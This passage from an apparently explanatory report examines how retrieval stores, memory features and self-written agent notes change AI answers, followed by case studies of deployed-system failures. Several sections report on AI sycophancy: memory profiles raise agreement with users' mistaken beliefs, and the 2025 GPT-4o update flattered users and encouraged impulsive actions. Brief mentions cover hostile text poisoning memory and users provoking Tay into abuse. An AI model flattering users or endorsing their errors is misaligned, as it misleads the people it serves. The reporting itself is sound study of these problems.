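The Wikipedia swap by Lewis and colleagues replaced the whole store at once. Kim and colleagues tested smaller changes, such as typing errors, irrelevant sentences and different chunk boundaries. From each of five data sets, they used 300 questions that the model answered correctly with the documents and incorrectly without them. After each change, they checked whether the answer changed when it should have and stayed the same otherwise.

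Changes to the documents or the index led to inconsistent behaviour in 6.0% to 8.1% of tests, depending on the data set. Shifting the chunk boundaries by 128 words led to inconsistent behaviour in 7.3% to 11.0%, even though the text was the same. Routine maintenance can therefore alter an answer when no fact has changed. The researchers kept only questions that gave consistent results in ten trials, so chance probably explains little of the inconsistency.

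Adding a passage that contradicted the original fact caused more failures, in 11.5% to 27.6% of tests. A good response would have adopted the new statement or pointed out the conflict.

These rates may be higher than in many live systems because the test system fetched only one chunk per question by default. Together, fetching more chunks, using a stronger language model and having a model re-sort the results repaired 43% of the faults the researchers tried to fix.

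### When old and new information conflict

Many document stores contain both an old and a new version of the same fact. Ouyang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, three passages, one of which contained the right answer. When the other two were unhelpful, the model answered correctly 93% of the time and gave a wrong or misleading answer 4% of the time. When one of those two was an outdated version of the right passage, the figures were 81% and 14%. The researchers included the date of each passage in the prompt and told the model to prefer the latest information.

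The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but differently for different models. Llama was correct 88% of the time with the newest passage first and 74% with the oldest first. Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model, did better with the oldest first (64% against 41%). Newer models may handle dates better, but removing superseded pages from the search is safer than relying on the model to ignore them.

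Retrieved text can also contradict what the model learned in training, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls a context-memory conflict. *Task Matters* (2025) found that these conflicts made models less accurate on every kind of task that required knowledge. The less plausible a passage was, the more the models relied on their training. This helps when the passage is false, but it could also make a model ignore news that is surprising but true.

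Retrieval is most useful for facts that change often, but *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that new text is less likely to change a model's answers about these facts. Training data may contain several versions of them.

Even so, retrieval usually helps a lot with recent events. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested models on events from January 2024 to October 2025. The models' training data ended in 2023. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

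| System | Facts from before 2024 | New facts, one date | New facts, several sources | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 46 | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the new facts | 35 | 71 | 10 | 40 |
| Llama with retrieval | 11 | 80 | 17 | 45 |
| GPT-4o alone | 61 | 15 | 5 | 67 |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 10 | 87 | 25 | 65 |
| GPT-4o with Chronos | 64 | 96 | 71 | 71 |

With retrieval, GPT-4o's score on simple new facts rose from 15% to 87%, but its score on older facts fell from 61% to 10%. The score on older facts fell because the store it retrieved from covered only 2024 and 2025, and the prompt told the model to use only retrieved facts. Chronos, the researchers' own method, also prompts the model to recall relevant history and sorts all the facts by date. With Chronos, GPT-4o answered 64% of the questions about older facts correctly, but only 6% without the recall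 step.

A strict instruction to use only the documents therefore has a drawback, but it can also stop a model from adding claims of its own. In LinkedIn's tests, an agent with such constraints made claims missing from the retrieved articles in under 0.1% of answers, compared with 5.3% for basic retrieval. This measures how closely the agent follows the articles, not whether the articles are right, so an agent that accurately repeats an outdated policy would get a perfect score.

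### Replacing the embedding model

A company can usually update one document by re-embedding its chunks. If it replaces the embedding model, however, it has to re-embed every document, because embeddings from independently trained models are not compatible (*Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility*, 2026).

Suppose the shop's new embedding model keeps the similarities between texts the same but rotates every list by 90 degrees. The question about returns becomes (−0.6, 0.8). If the index still contains the old lists, the question's similarity to the returns policy falls from 0.96 to 0.28, while its similarity to the parking rules rises from 0 to 1, so the assistant would fetch the parking rules. Re-embedding all the chunks with the new model restores the correct match.

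According to *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), companies usually switch to a new embedding model by re-embedding every document, building and testing a second index, directing searches to it and then deleting the old one. With hundreds of millions of documents, this takes days on specialised chips, and the company has to store both indexes in the meantime.

An adapter is a small program that converts new-style question embeddings into the old style, so that the old index still works. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reports that one adapter kept 95% to 99% of the new model's recall, the share of relevant results that a search finds. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is the wrong comparison, because an adapter is useful only if it beats the old model. In a typical upgrade, the old model found 83.4% of relevant passages in its top ten results and the new one found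 88.1%, so the old model already had almost 95% of the new one's recall. The best of five kinds of adapter reached only 64%, so keeping the old model would have been better.

Another method uses the old index to retrieve 50 passages for each question, then embeds and re-sorts them with the new model. In the same upgrade, it almost matched the new model's recall after embedding about 26% of the passages. The company still has to embed the rest before it can delete the old index.

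Rebuilding an index can change answers even when the rebuild succeeds. When Kim and colleagues replaced a small embedding model with a larger one and rebuilt the index, the share of tests with inconsistent results ranged from zero on one data set to 13.6% on another. It therefore makes sense to test a new embedding model as carefully as a new language model.

### Does retrieval make a system learn?

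Retrieval lets a system learn facts in a limited sense. Once the index includes a new policy, the next answer can use it, and deleting the policy removes it from later searches. Changing or removing a fact in the model's weights is much harder. LinkedIn's engineers chose retrieval over fine-tuning partly because support information changes too quickly for retraining to keep up.

Retrieval does not make the model itself more capable. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it left GPT-4o's common-sense score almost unchanged, and the model still answered only a quarter of the questions that combined several sources. Chronos raised that figure to 71% with the same weights by improving the software around the model, not by having the model learn from earlier questions.

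Retrieved text can change a model's habits temporarily. If a shop stores a style guide and the system fetches it for every question, the assistant may write more politely, but it will probably return to its old style when the guide is missing. LinkedIn changes its agent's habits through the system prompt instead. Software tries out new prompts, usually once a week, and releases a better one after testing. In a two-week trial, the redesigned agent increased the share of users sent to the right kind of help by 30.6 percentage points. The trial changed the prompts, retrieval and evaluation process together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

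Some designs eventually put retrieved facts into the model's weights. PentaRAG collects questions, retrieved passages and answers, and periodically fine-tunes the language model on them. The model may then answer questions about a shop's return policy without looking it up, but deleting the document would no longer be enough to remove the policy from the system.

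## What do memory features change?

Memory features work much like retrieval, but the stored text comes mainly from one user's earlier conversations and normally affects only that user's answers. A chatbot can therefore answer the same question differently in March and June, or for two people on the same day, even though the model has not changed.

### How chatbots write memories

The simplest memory is a list of facts. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT's original "saved memories" of April 2024 relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Gemini has a similar list. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, users add facts, such as that they don't own a car, by typing them into the settings or asking the chatbot to remember them.

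A list misses anything that nobody wrote down, and its entries become outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past chats and picks out what is worth remembering. A more capable version, released in June 2026, keeps a summary of the user up to date, so "You're going to Singapore in July" can become "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. If the summary didn't change, ChatGPT might still recommend restaurants in Singapore after the user had returned home.

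The older version of Claude's memory, which some Enterprise customers still have, summarises a user's chats every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The current version saves separate topics during the chat. Each topic is a short text file, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks, uses the same files when it runs in the cloud and can leave notes there for later sessions.

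| Design | What it keeps | Who decides | When the model uses it | Where users can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories | A list of facts | The user or ChatGPT | When relevant | A list in the settings |
| ChatGPT, improved memory | A summary drawn from many chats | Background software, with the user's corrections | When it is likely to improve the answer | A summary page, and sources under some answers |
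| Claude, memory | Short files on separate topics | Claude or the user | From the next conversation | A list of topics in the settings |
| Claude, chat search (paid plans) | The past chats themselves | The user, by having the chats | When the user refers to an earlier chat | Search steps and links in the chat |
| Gemini, saved info | A list of facts and instructions | The user | When relevant | A list in the settings, and a label under some answers |

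Some memory features also read material from outside the chats. Gemini's Personal Intelligence can use Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube history if the user connects them. In March 2026, Google offered it only to adult subscribers in the United States who used Gemini in English. ChatGPT can use connected apps on some plans, so an email from a colleague may change its answers even if the user never mentions it. Hostile text can also corrupt stored memory, and the damage can last after the conversation ends.

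### Checking and deleting a memory

A user who wants to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer gets only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary page may omit details and that the sources under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Claude's topic files are easier to check because the user can read and edit each one.

Deleting a fact often takes several steps because it can be stored in more than one place. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT about a new job and it saves a memory. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the memory, and if the user deletes only the memory, ChatGPT may learn the fact again from the chat. The user has to delete both, along with any copies in the summary, files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up.

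Claude's older memory feature removed deleted chats from its summary within a day, but the redesigned version keeps the related topics until the user deletes them separately. To remove information from Gemini's memory, users must delete the relevant chats and disconnect the app that contains it. Changes to the data in a connected app may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

Users can also keep a conversation out of memory by starting it as a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. A temporary chat can still use existing memories unless the user chooses otherwise.

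### How many people use memory

Memory is now widely available, and many people have it without having chosen it. Claude's memory is on by default for individual users on free and paid plans, but off by default for Team and Enterprise customers. It was released to all users in March 2026, according to Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*. PPC Land reported that Gemini's memory of past chats was on by default when it reached the United Kingdom in late April 2026. TechYes reported that ChatGPT's memory was on by default in its first test in 2024. OpenAI began rolling out the 2026 version to paying users in the US. It had cut the computing this version needed to about a fifth, and planned to extend it to free users within weeks.

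Figures on actual use come from small or unusual samples, all of ChatGPT users:

- Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, found saved memories in the data of 65 out of 80 regular users (81%), mostly in Europe and the US.
- Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found them for 766 out of 1,057 users (72%) in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.
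- In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of people using ChatGPT for software work, 14 out of 20 participants had them (70%).

Roughly three quarters of these users therefore had something stored. The share among all users is probably lower, because the first two studies left out people who rarely used ChatGPT. But all three studies counted only saved memories, and some users without any may still have had answers based on their past chats. A saved memory also doesn't necessarily affect many answers. Zaman and Hoque found memory updates in only about 4% of conversations (7,051 out of 179,057), though some of those conversations may have taken place before the feature existed.

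Few of the memories came from a direct request. Dash and colleagues found a request to remember or forget something in 84 of 2,050 cases (4%), and Zaman and Hoque found one in 4.6%. Both teams searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have missed a request such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". Even if they missed half of the requests, ChatGPT would have saved about nine in ten memories without being asked. This part of the system therefore updates itself in the strict sense used in this report.

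### Agreement with the user

Memory should make answers more relevant, and models use the facts they receive. In the simulated conversations of *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna used facts about the user in 40% of conversations when it had them in memory and 11% when it did not. For another model, Flash, the shares were 81% and 28%. Two products that store the same facts can therefore personalise their answers to very different degrees.

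The best-studied side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should not. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and send an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Forum members had judged the poster to be wrong in all ten, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest any wrongdoing.

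Each model answered with no background, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile drawn from that history. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic with no background, and the change in percentage points when the model had the chat history or the profile.

| Model | No background | With full chat history | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
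| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile increased agreement much more than the full conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with the profile may matter more than the facts in it. Some of the change had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length made Llama 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini nine. The researchers used prompts based on earlier research to create the profiles and supply them to the models, so the results don't measure the memory features in the companies' own apps.

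The same study tested whether political explanations shifted towards the user's views, using full chat histories instead of memory profiles. The explanations shifted only when the model could work out those views from the chats, and then by a modest quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

### How a correction gets lost

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, investigated why condensed memories have this effect. They took science, medical and moral questions with agreed answers and generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief that bears on the question. They then passed each conversation to one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS or Zep), which developers can add to a chatbot, and asked the question in a new chat. They measured sycophancy as

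S = (right answers that switched to the user's mistake) / (answers that were right without any background).

The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| What the model received | Correct, science and medicine | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Correct, moral | Sycophancy, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 87.9% | 1.1% | 89.7% | 5.7% |
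| Memories from Zep | 85.7% | 3.7% | 78.6% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 86.3% | 2.6% | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 85.7% | 3.5% | 55.7% | 41.2% |

Memory did little harm to the science and medical answers, but with Mem0 the model did barely better than guessing on the two-option moral questions. The other four models also became more sycophantic with memory.

The problem arises mostly when the software decides what to keep. Suppose a user writes that it's fine to read a partner's messages when worried, and the chatbot explains why it disagrees. A system that extracts facts only from the user's side may store "User believes it is fine to read a partner's messages when worried" and drop the objection. In a later chat, the model receives the opinion as a fact about the person it is supposed to help. Mem0 kept an average of only 1.3 memories from each moral conversation, and its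 sycophancy rate was about the same whether the chatbot had objected strongly (42.1%) or been supportive (43.7%), but fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

The wording around the memories also increased sycophancy. With a plain prompt, sycophancy on the moral questions was 12.6% for full conversations and 27.7% for extracted memories. A prompt that presented the same text as memories raised these figures to 21.4% and 31.2%. This supports Jain and colleagues' suggestion that the instructions matter, but in this test the choice of what to store had a larger effect.

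Bensal and colleagues then tried three changes to Mem0. A warning that memories may contain opinions or mistakes reduced sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Including the chatbot's side of the conversation reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing the extracted facts with a short summary of both sides reduced it to 12.8%. The summaries also did slightly better than Mem0 on a separate test of factual recall (75.7% against 73.6%). But the researchers had no method for updating old summaries, which might contradict each other after months of use.

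GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in the students' study, while the newer GPT-5.2 became much more sycophantic here. The difference probably comes more from the tests than from the models. Bensal and colleagues stored a mistaken belief about the same question they later asked, whereas the students' profiles contained ordinary details that were rarely relevant to the dilemmas. Most everyday use is probably closer to the students' chats, but someone with a firm wrong belief about a medicine may well ask about it again.

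Memories other than a user's false beliefs can also mislead a model. *PersistBench* (2026) tests memories that invite flattery about a person's identity and memories that present the user as an expert. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that replies with memory contained more agreement and softening phrases, and that more sophisticated memory systems tended to personalise too much. Its prompt encouraged the model to act as the user's friend, which may have made the replies more deferential than an ordinary assistant's.

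### Errors that last

A mistake in a chat without memory usually affects only that chat, while a stored mistake can affect every later conversation in which the model treats it as relevant. The user may not know the mistake has been stored.

Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the memory entries they studied to be directly grounded in the conversation. The other 16% had weaker support but could still be correct guesses.

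A true statement can also become false if it is stored without a date. In an example from Zaman and Hoque, a question about a passing illness became an entry about a user with "a persistent dry cough". If the user asks about exercise a year later, the chatbot might recommend something gentle because of a cough that went away long ago. Zaman and Hoque do not measure how often this happens. In *Biased or Personalized?*, participants found the memories stored about them generally accurate, although several noticed outdated entries or details from one-off conversations.

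OpenAI's 2026 redesign is meant to correct such entries automatically. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* (2026), a post by a software vendor, reports that ChatGPT's success at recalling facts in OpenAI's own tests rose from 41.5% with the 2024 version to 82.8% with the redesign. Those tests measure whether ChatGPT uses a fact correctly when a question calls for it, so they don't show how many false or outdated facts it keeps.

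Even an accurate, current memory can come up at the wrong moment. One companion-app user interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) described a role-play in which the character abandoned a life-or-death conflict to comfort the user about a remembered fear of thunder. The interviews do not show how common such interruptions are.

### Agents that rewrite their own notes

An agent can get better at a task without training by saving notes on how to do it. Suppose an agent prepares a monthly sales report and discovers that one branch records its sales in euros. If it writes this down, it can convert the figures correctly next month. It could also save a short program that does the conversion, or add a line to its own instructions. All of these change the agent's stored text and leave the model's weights as they were.

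Cowork can build up this kind of knowledge. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user explains once how a team defines its metrics, and Cowork uses those definitions in every quarterly review it prepares afterwards. This can also spread errors. If the team changes a definition and nobody tells Claude, each new review will use the old definition until someone corrects the file.

An agent's designers influence what it learns by telling it what to write down. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares the code and prompts of twelve open-source companion agents. One of them, Leon, extracts facts, preferences and commitments. Another, Psycheros, has a model write first-person memories of meaningful experiences, their emotional tone and their importance to the relationship. It supplies these memories in later turns, along with descriptions of itself and the user. After the same conversation about a missed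 deadline, Leon might store the new date while Psycheros might store how upset the user was, so their later replies would differ even if both used the same language model.

Some agents also discard memories. Ombre-Brain scores each memory for importance and emotional strength, and can move low-scoring ones to an archive. This limits clutter, but a dull fact such as a change of address could score low and still be needed. The comparison covers what the programs are built to do and doesn't test whether their notes make them more helpful over time.

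Developers usually check an agent's notes less carefully than a new model. LinkedIn's support agent also improves without new weights, but the company tests each new system prompt before releasing it. There is little time to run such a test on a note that takes effect in the next conversation. The agent can keep following a saved note, whether it holds a useful shortcut or a bad habit, until a user notices the difference in the agent's work.

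### Testing a system with memory

Developers often test a model by sending it questions without any personal background. If the model is deployed with memory switched on, those results apply only to users whose memory is empty. In the experiment by Bensal and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 94.8% on the moral questions without memories and 55.7% with memories from Mem0, although its weights were the same. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) argues that evaluations should take personalisation into account, and describes a test in which ChatGPT users pasted set questions into their own accounts.

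Developers can't test every possible memory, because even twenty facts that may each be present or absent give about a million combinations (2²⁰). They can test a sample of profiles instead, but rare problems are easy to miss. If a model gives dangerous advice to 1% of users because of something in their memory, a random sample of 38 profiles has a 68% chance (0.99³⁸) of including none of those users. A sample of about 300 would reduce that chance to 5%. Real profiles are also hard to collect because they contain private information.

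The result of such a test can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Users add memories every day, and the maker may change how the software writes or selects them. When Anthropic moved Claude users to its new memory design in 2026, it let them export their old memory until 9 September in case anything was missing. To reproduce an earlier answer, an investigator would need the question, the model version and the user's memory as it was at the time.

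Users can make a rougher check of whether memory is changing an answer by asking the same question several times with memory and several times without it. Repetition helps because a single pair of answers might differ by chance. ChatGPT offers temporary chats without personalisation, and Gemini has an option to regenerate an answer without it.

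## What has gone wrong, with and without updates?

A deployed system can fail because its model stayed the same while the world changed, or because an update was faulty. Both have happened at well-known organisations, several of which have published their own accounts.

### Models that did not keep up

Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published official figures, typically about two weeks late. Google's engineers built the model by comparing 50 million search terms with only 1,152 official figures. With so many terms, some matched the flu by chance. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rose and fell with the flu season, so the engineers removed them by hand.

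Google Flu Trends failed to capture the swine flu epidemic that began in the spring of 2009, as Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues note in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The first version of the model had partly learned to detect winter rather than flu. Google updated it that year and then left it almost unchanged until October 2013. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's.

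The model's inputs were always fresh because it used current searches, but Google was also changing its search engine. In 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. If someone with a cold sees "flu" among the results and searches for it, flu searches rise even though no more people have flu. This probably explains part of the error, but outsiders could not confirm it because Google never published the model's 45 search terms. Alarming news reports may also have contributed, although they can't easily explain two years of overestimates.

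Much of the error was correctable because it persisted from week to week. Suppose Google's model estimated 4% two weeks ago and the CDC now reports a true figure of 2%. Halving this week's estimate would probably bring it closer to the truth. Between 2011 and 2013, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, while a forecast from older CDC figures alone had an average error of 0.31. Combining the two and correcting for Google's recent errors reduced the average error to 0.23. The searches therefore contained useful information, and the CDC supplied the labels Google needed to recalibrate regularly.

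Staff at a Michigan hospital noticed a failing model much sooner. The University of Michigan used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, to warn staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 patient arrived, the hospital switched off the alerts because nurses reported getting too many. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chairs the committee that made the decision, blame a change in the hospital's patients. A fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many of the new patients had a fever because of COVID-19, so P(y|x) had changed.

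Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the third week before the first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

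Part of that rise would have happened even with a perfectly accurate model, because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the absence of healthier patients alone would have left the number of alerts about the same or lowered it, so the extra 410 alerts a day must have come from more seriously ill patients, false alarms, or both. Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, so their figures can't separate these causes. Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious but give no error rate.

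The hospital had a good reason to switch off the alerts even if many were accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis, and that these were not always appropriate for COVID-19. But without the alerts, staff might have recognised some cases of sepsis later. Neither paper measures how often this happened.

Instacart, a grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether the person collecting an order will find each item in the shop. In mid-March 2020, customers began stockpiling toilet paper, eggs and cleaning products. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the company's own measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. By early June it was back to about 85%.

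Instacart's engineers retrained the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks. The shorter window dropped pre-pandemic data sooner but contained fewer examples, especially of rarely bought items. The engineers also adjusted the model's training settings.

Instacart also ran the model more often, which gives it newer inputs but does not change its weights. Vanian reports that Instacart went from scoring its items every three hours to every hour. Instacart says it doubled the rate, and in a later post it gives the old interval as two to four hours. The figures may describe different stages of the same change.

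According to Instacart's *How Instacart’s Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, retraining was a difficult way to balance the company's competing aims in a crisis, so the company also built adjustable thresholds. Suppose the app normally offers any item with at least a 60% predicted chance of being in stock. During a sudden shortage, shoppers might find items with a 60% prediction only 40% of the time, and those with an 80% prediction about 60% of the time. Raising the threshold to 80% would prevent many failed orders before the model had enough new data to adapt, but it would also hide some items that were in stock. The published accounts do not show how much of the recovery came from each measure and how much from shops restocking.

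### Zillow's disputed losses

Zillow, a US property website, began buying houses in 2018 through a business called Zillow Offers. It made cash offers based partly on an algorithm, renovated the houses and resold them. In November 2021 it announced it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million on homes it had bought in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy.

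Zillow blamed the difficulty of predicting prices. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the error rate was "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). The market had changed. Zillow seemed to buy most often in the $250,000 to $500,000 range. Sales of homes at those prices were 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but growth later slowed to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021). The comparison with the first months of the pandemic probably exaggerated the peak. Because the figures count sales rather than prices, they are only indirect evidence that Zillow's price forecasts had become outdated.

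Shareholders who sued the company gave a different account, summarised in court orders attached to a US Supreme Court petition (Zillow Group, 2026). They allege that Zillow was falling behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy houses faster. Purchasing managers allegedly added up to 7% to the algorithm's prices, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand. If the allegation is true, people deliberately raised the model's prices, and much of the overpayment may have had little to do with the model's age.

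The shareholders also allege that Zillow reduced its contractors' rates and the amount of work in each job. Many contractors then turned down projects, and unrenovated houses accumulated. Zillow itself reported shortages of renovation and resale capacity. Renovation delays can make a good forecast useless, because a price estimate for a sale in three months may be wrong for a sale in six.

Another possible cause is adverse selection, which arises when sellers know more about their houses than the buyer does. Suppose an algorithm values three similar-looking houses at $400,000 each. Their true values are $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000, so the estimates are right on average. If the company offers $400,000 for each house and owners accept any offer at or above their house's true value, it buys the two less valuable houses and overpays by an average of $10,000. If managers then add 7%, each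 offer rises to $428,000, all three owners accept, and the average overpayment rises to $28,000.

The economists Buchak and Matvos found that companies buying houses this way could profit only on the houses that were easiest to value and sell. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a business-school case study (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), presents adverse selection as one possible reason for Zillow's losses. Retraining would not remove the problem if the owner knows about a damp basement that is missing from the data.

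These explanations are compatible, and the public evidence does not show how much each contributed. There is little evidence that Zillow simply failed to update its model, since it had recently launched a new neural-network version of its home-value estimates. The lawsuit has not resolved the question either, because the courts decided only that shareholders could sue as a group and did not rule on whether their allegations were true. Zillow agreed in October 2026 to pay $212.5 million to end the case (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). If the court approves the settlement, there will probably be no trial to establish the cause.

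### Updates that caused failures

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested this version.

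OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose an accurate but blunt answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval makes up a share w of the reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the blunt answer earns 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3w, so training favours the flattering answer once w exceeds one third. If w starts at zero, two changes that each raise it by 0.2 would be harmless separately but not together.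 OpenAI similarly found that its changes, which also involved memory and newer data, had each looked beneficial when tested alone.

The update passed OpenAI's automatic tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and did well in an A/B test with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. The A/B test was probably a weak check on sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to earn. A higher reward did not guarantee better behaviour, as was also the case with Cursor's Composer.

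By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that behaviour problems could block a release. OpenAI gave an early assessment of the cause but did not publish how much each change contributed or how many conversations were affected.

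People at OpenAI chose to release that version. At Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, software released a faulty file that no one had reviewed. The file listed the input features for a machine learning model that estimates whether each request to a website comes from a bot. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and software sent it to every machine in the network so that the model could respond to new kinds of bots.

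At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed a database's permissions, which allowed a database query to see a second set of tables (Cloudflare, 2025). The query began listing duplicate features, and the feature file it produced exceeded the 200-feature limit in Cloudflare's traffic-handling software. The newer version of that software crashed, so visitors to many websites saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked many real visitors.

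A file that the system refreshed automatically caused a failure across the network. The fault did not involve the model's weights, and no one had trained or released a new model.

An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, about three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline. Within minutes, ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, also saw errors across many services that depended on Cloudflare. Finding the cause took much longer. Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it used. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault, and the engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted on another company's infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence.

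Cloudflare took almost three hours to diagnose the problem. It stopped producing new files at 14:24. Once engineers had tested an older file, releasing it took six minutes and restored most traffic by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. A check that rejected oversized files and kept the previous one would probably have prevented the outage. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and to add more switches for turning features off quickly.

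Cloudflare says that the model used about 60 features and that the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120, well below the limit of 200. The file may have contained more entries than the model used, or it may have more than doubled.

### What is known about Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in March 2016, seems at first to be a clear example of harmful learning from users. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. Many were offensive, and Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016).

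IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay's website claimed Tay became smarter the more people chatted with it. Peter Lee of Microsoft said that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack but, according to PCWorld, did not explain how the attack worked. Many outsiders believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then added their phrases to its vocabulary.

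Several mechanisms could have produced the same tweets. Tay may have repeated phrases when asked, without learning anything. It may have stored the phrases in a memory shared by all users and reused them with other people. Or Microsoft's software may have trained the model on new conversations, changing its weights. The website said chatting would make the experience "more personalized for you", which could mean that some of what Tay learned applied only to one person.

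Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with records of Tay's weights and the text it received before each tweet. Without such records, the case shows that users could make a public chatbot produce abuse within hours, but not that Tay was learning online in the sense used here.

### How operators noticed and fixed the faults

The table compares the cases. For Google Flu Trends, it covers the overestimates that began in 2011.

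| Case | What changed | Time before the first fix | How people noticed | What the operator did | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Searches, and probably the search engine | About two years | Comparison with official figures | Revised the model | Which changes caused the error |
| Michigan sepsis alert | Patients | Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 case | Nurses' reports | Switched off the alerts | How many alerts were false |
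| Instacart | Shopping and stock | Less than three months | A drop in accuracy | Retrained on recent data and ran the model more often | How much each measure helped |
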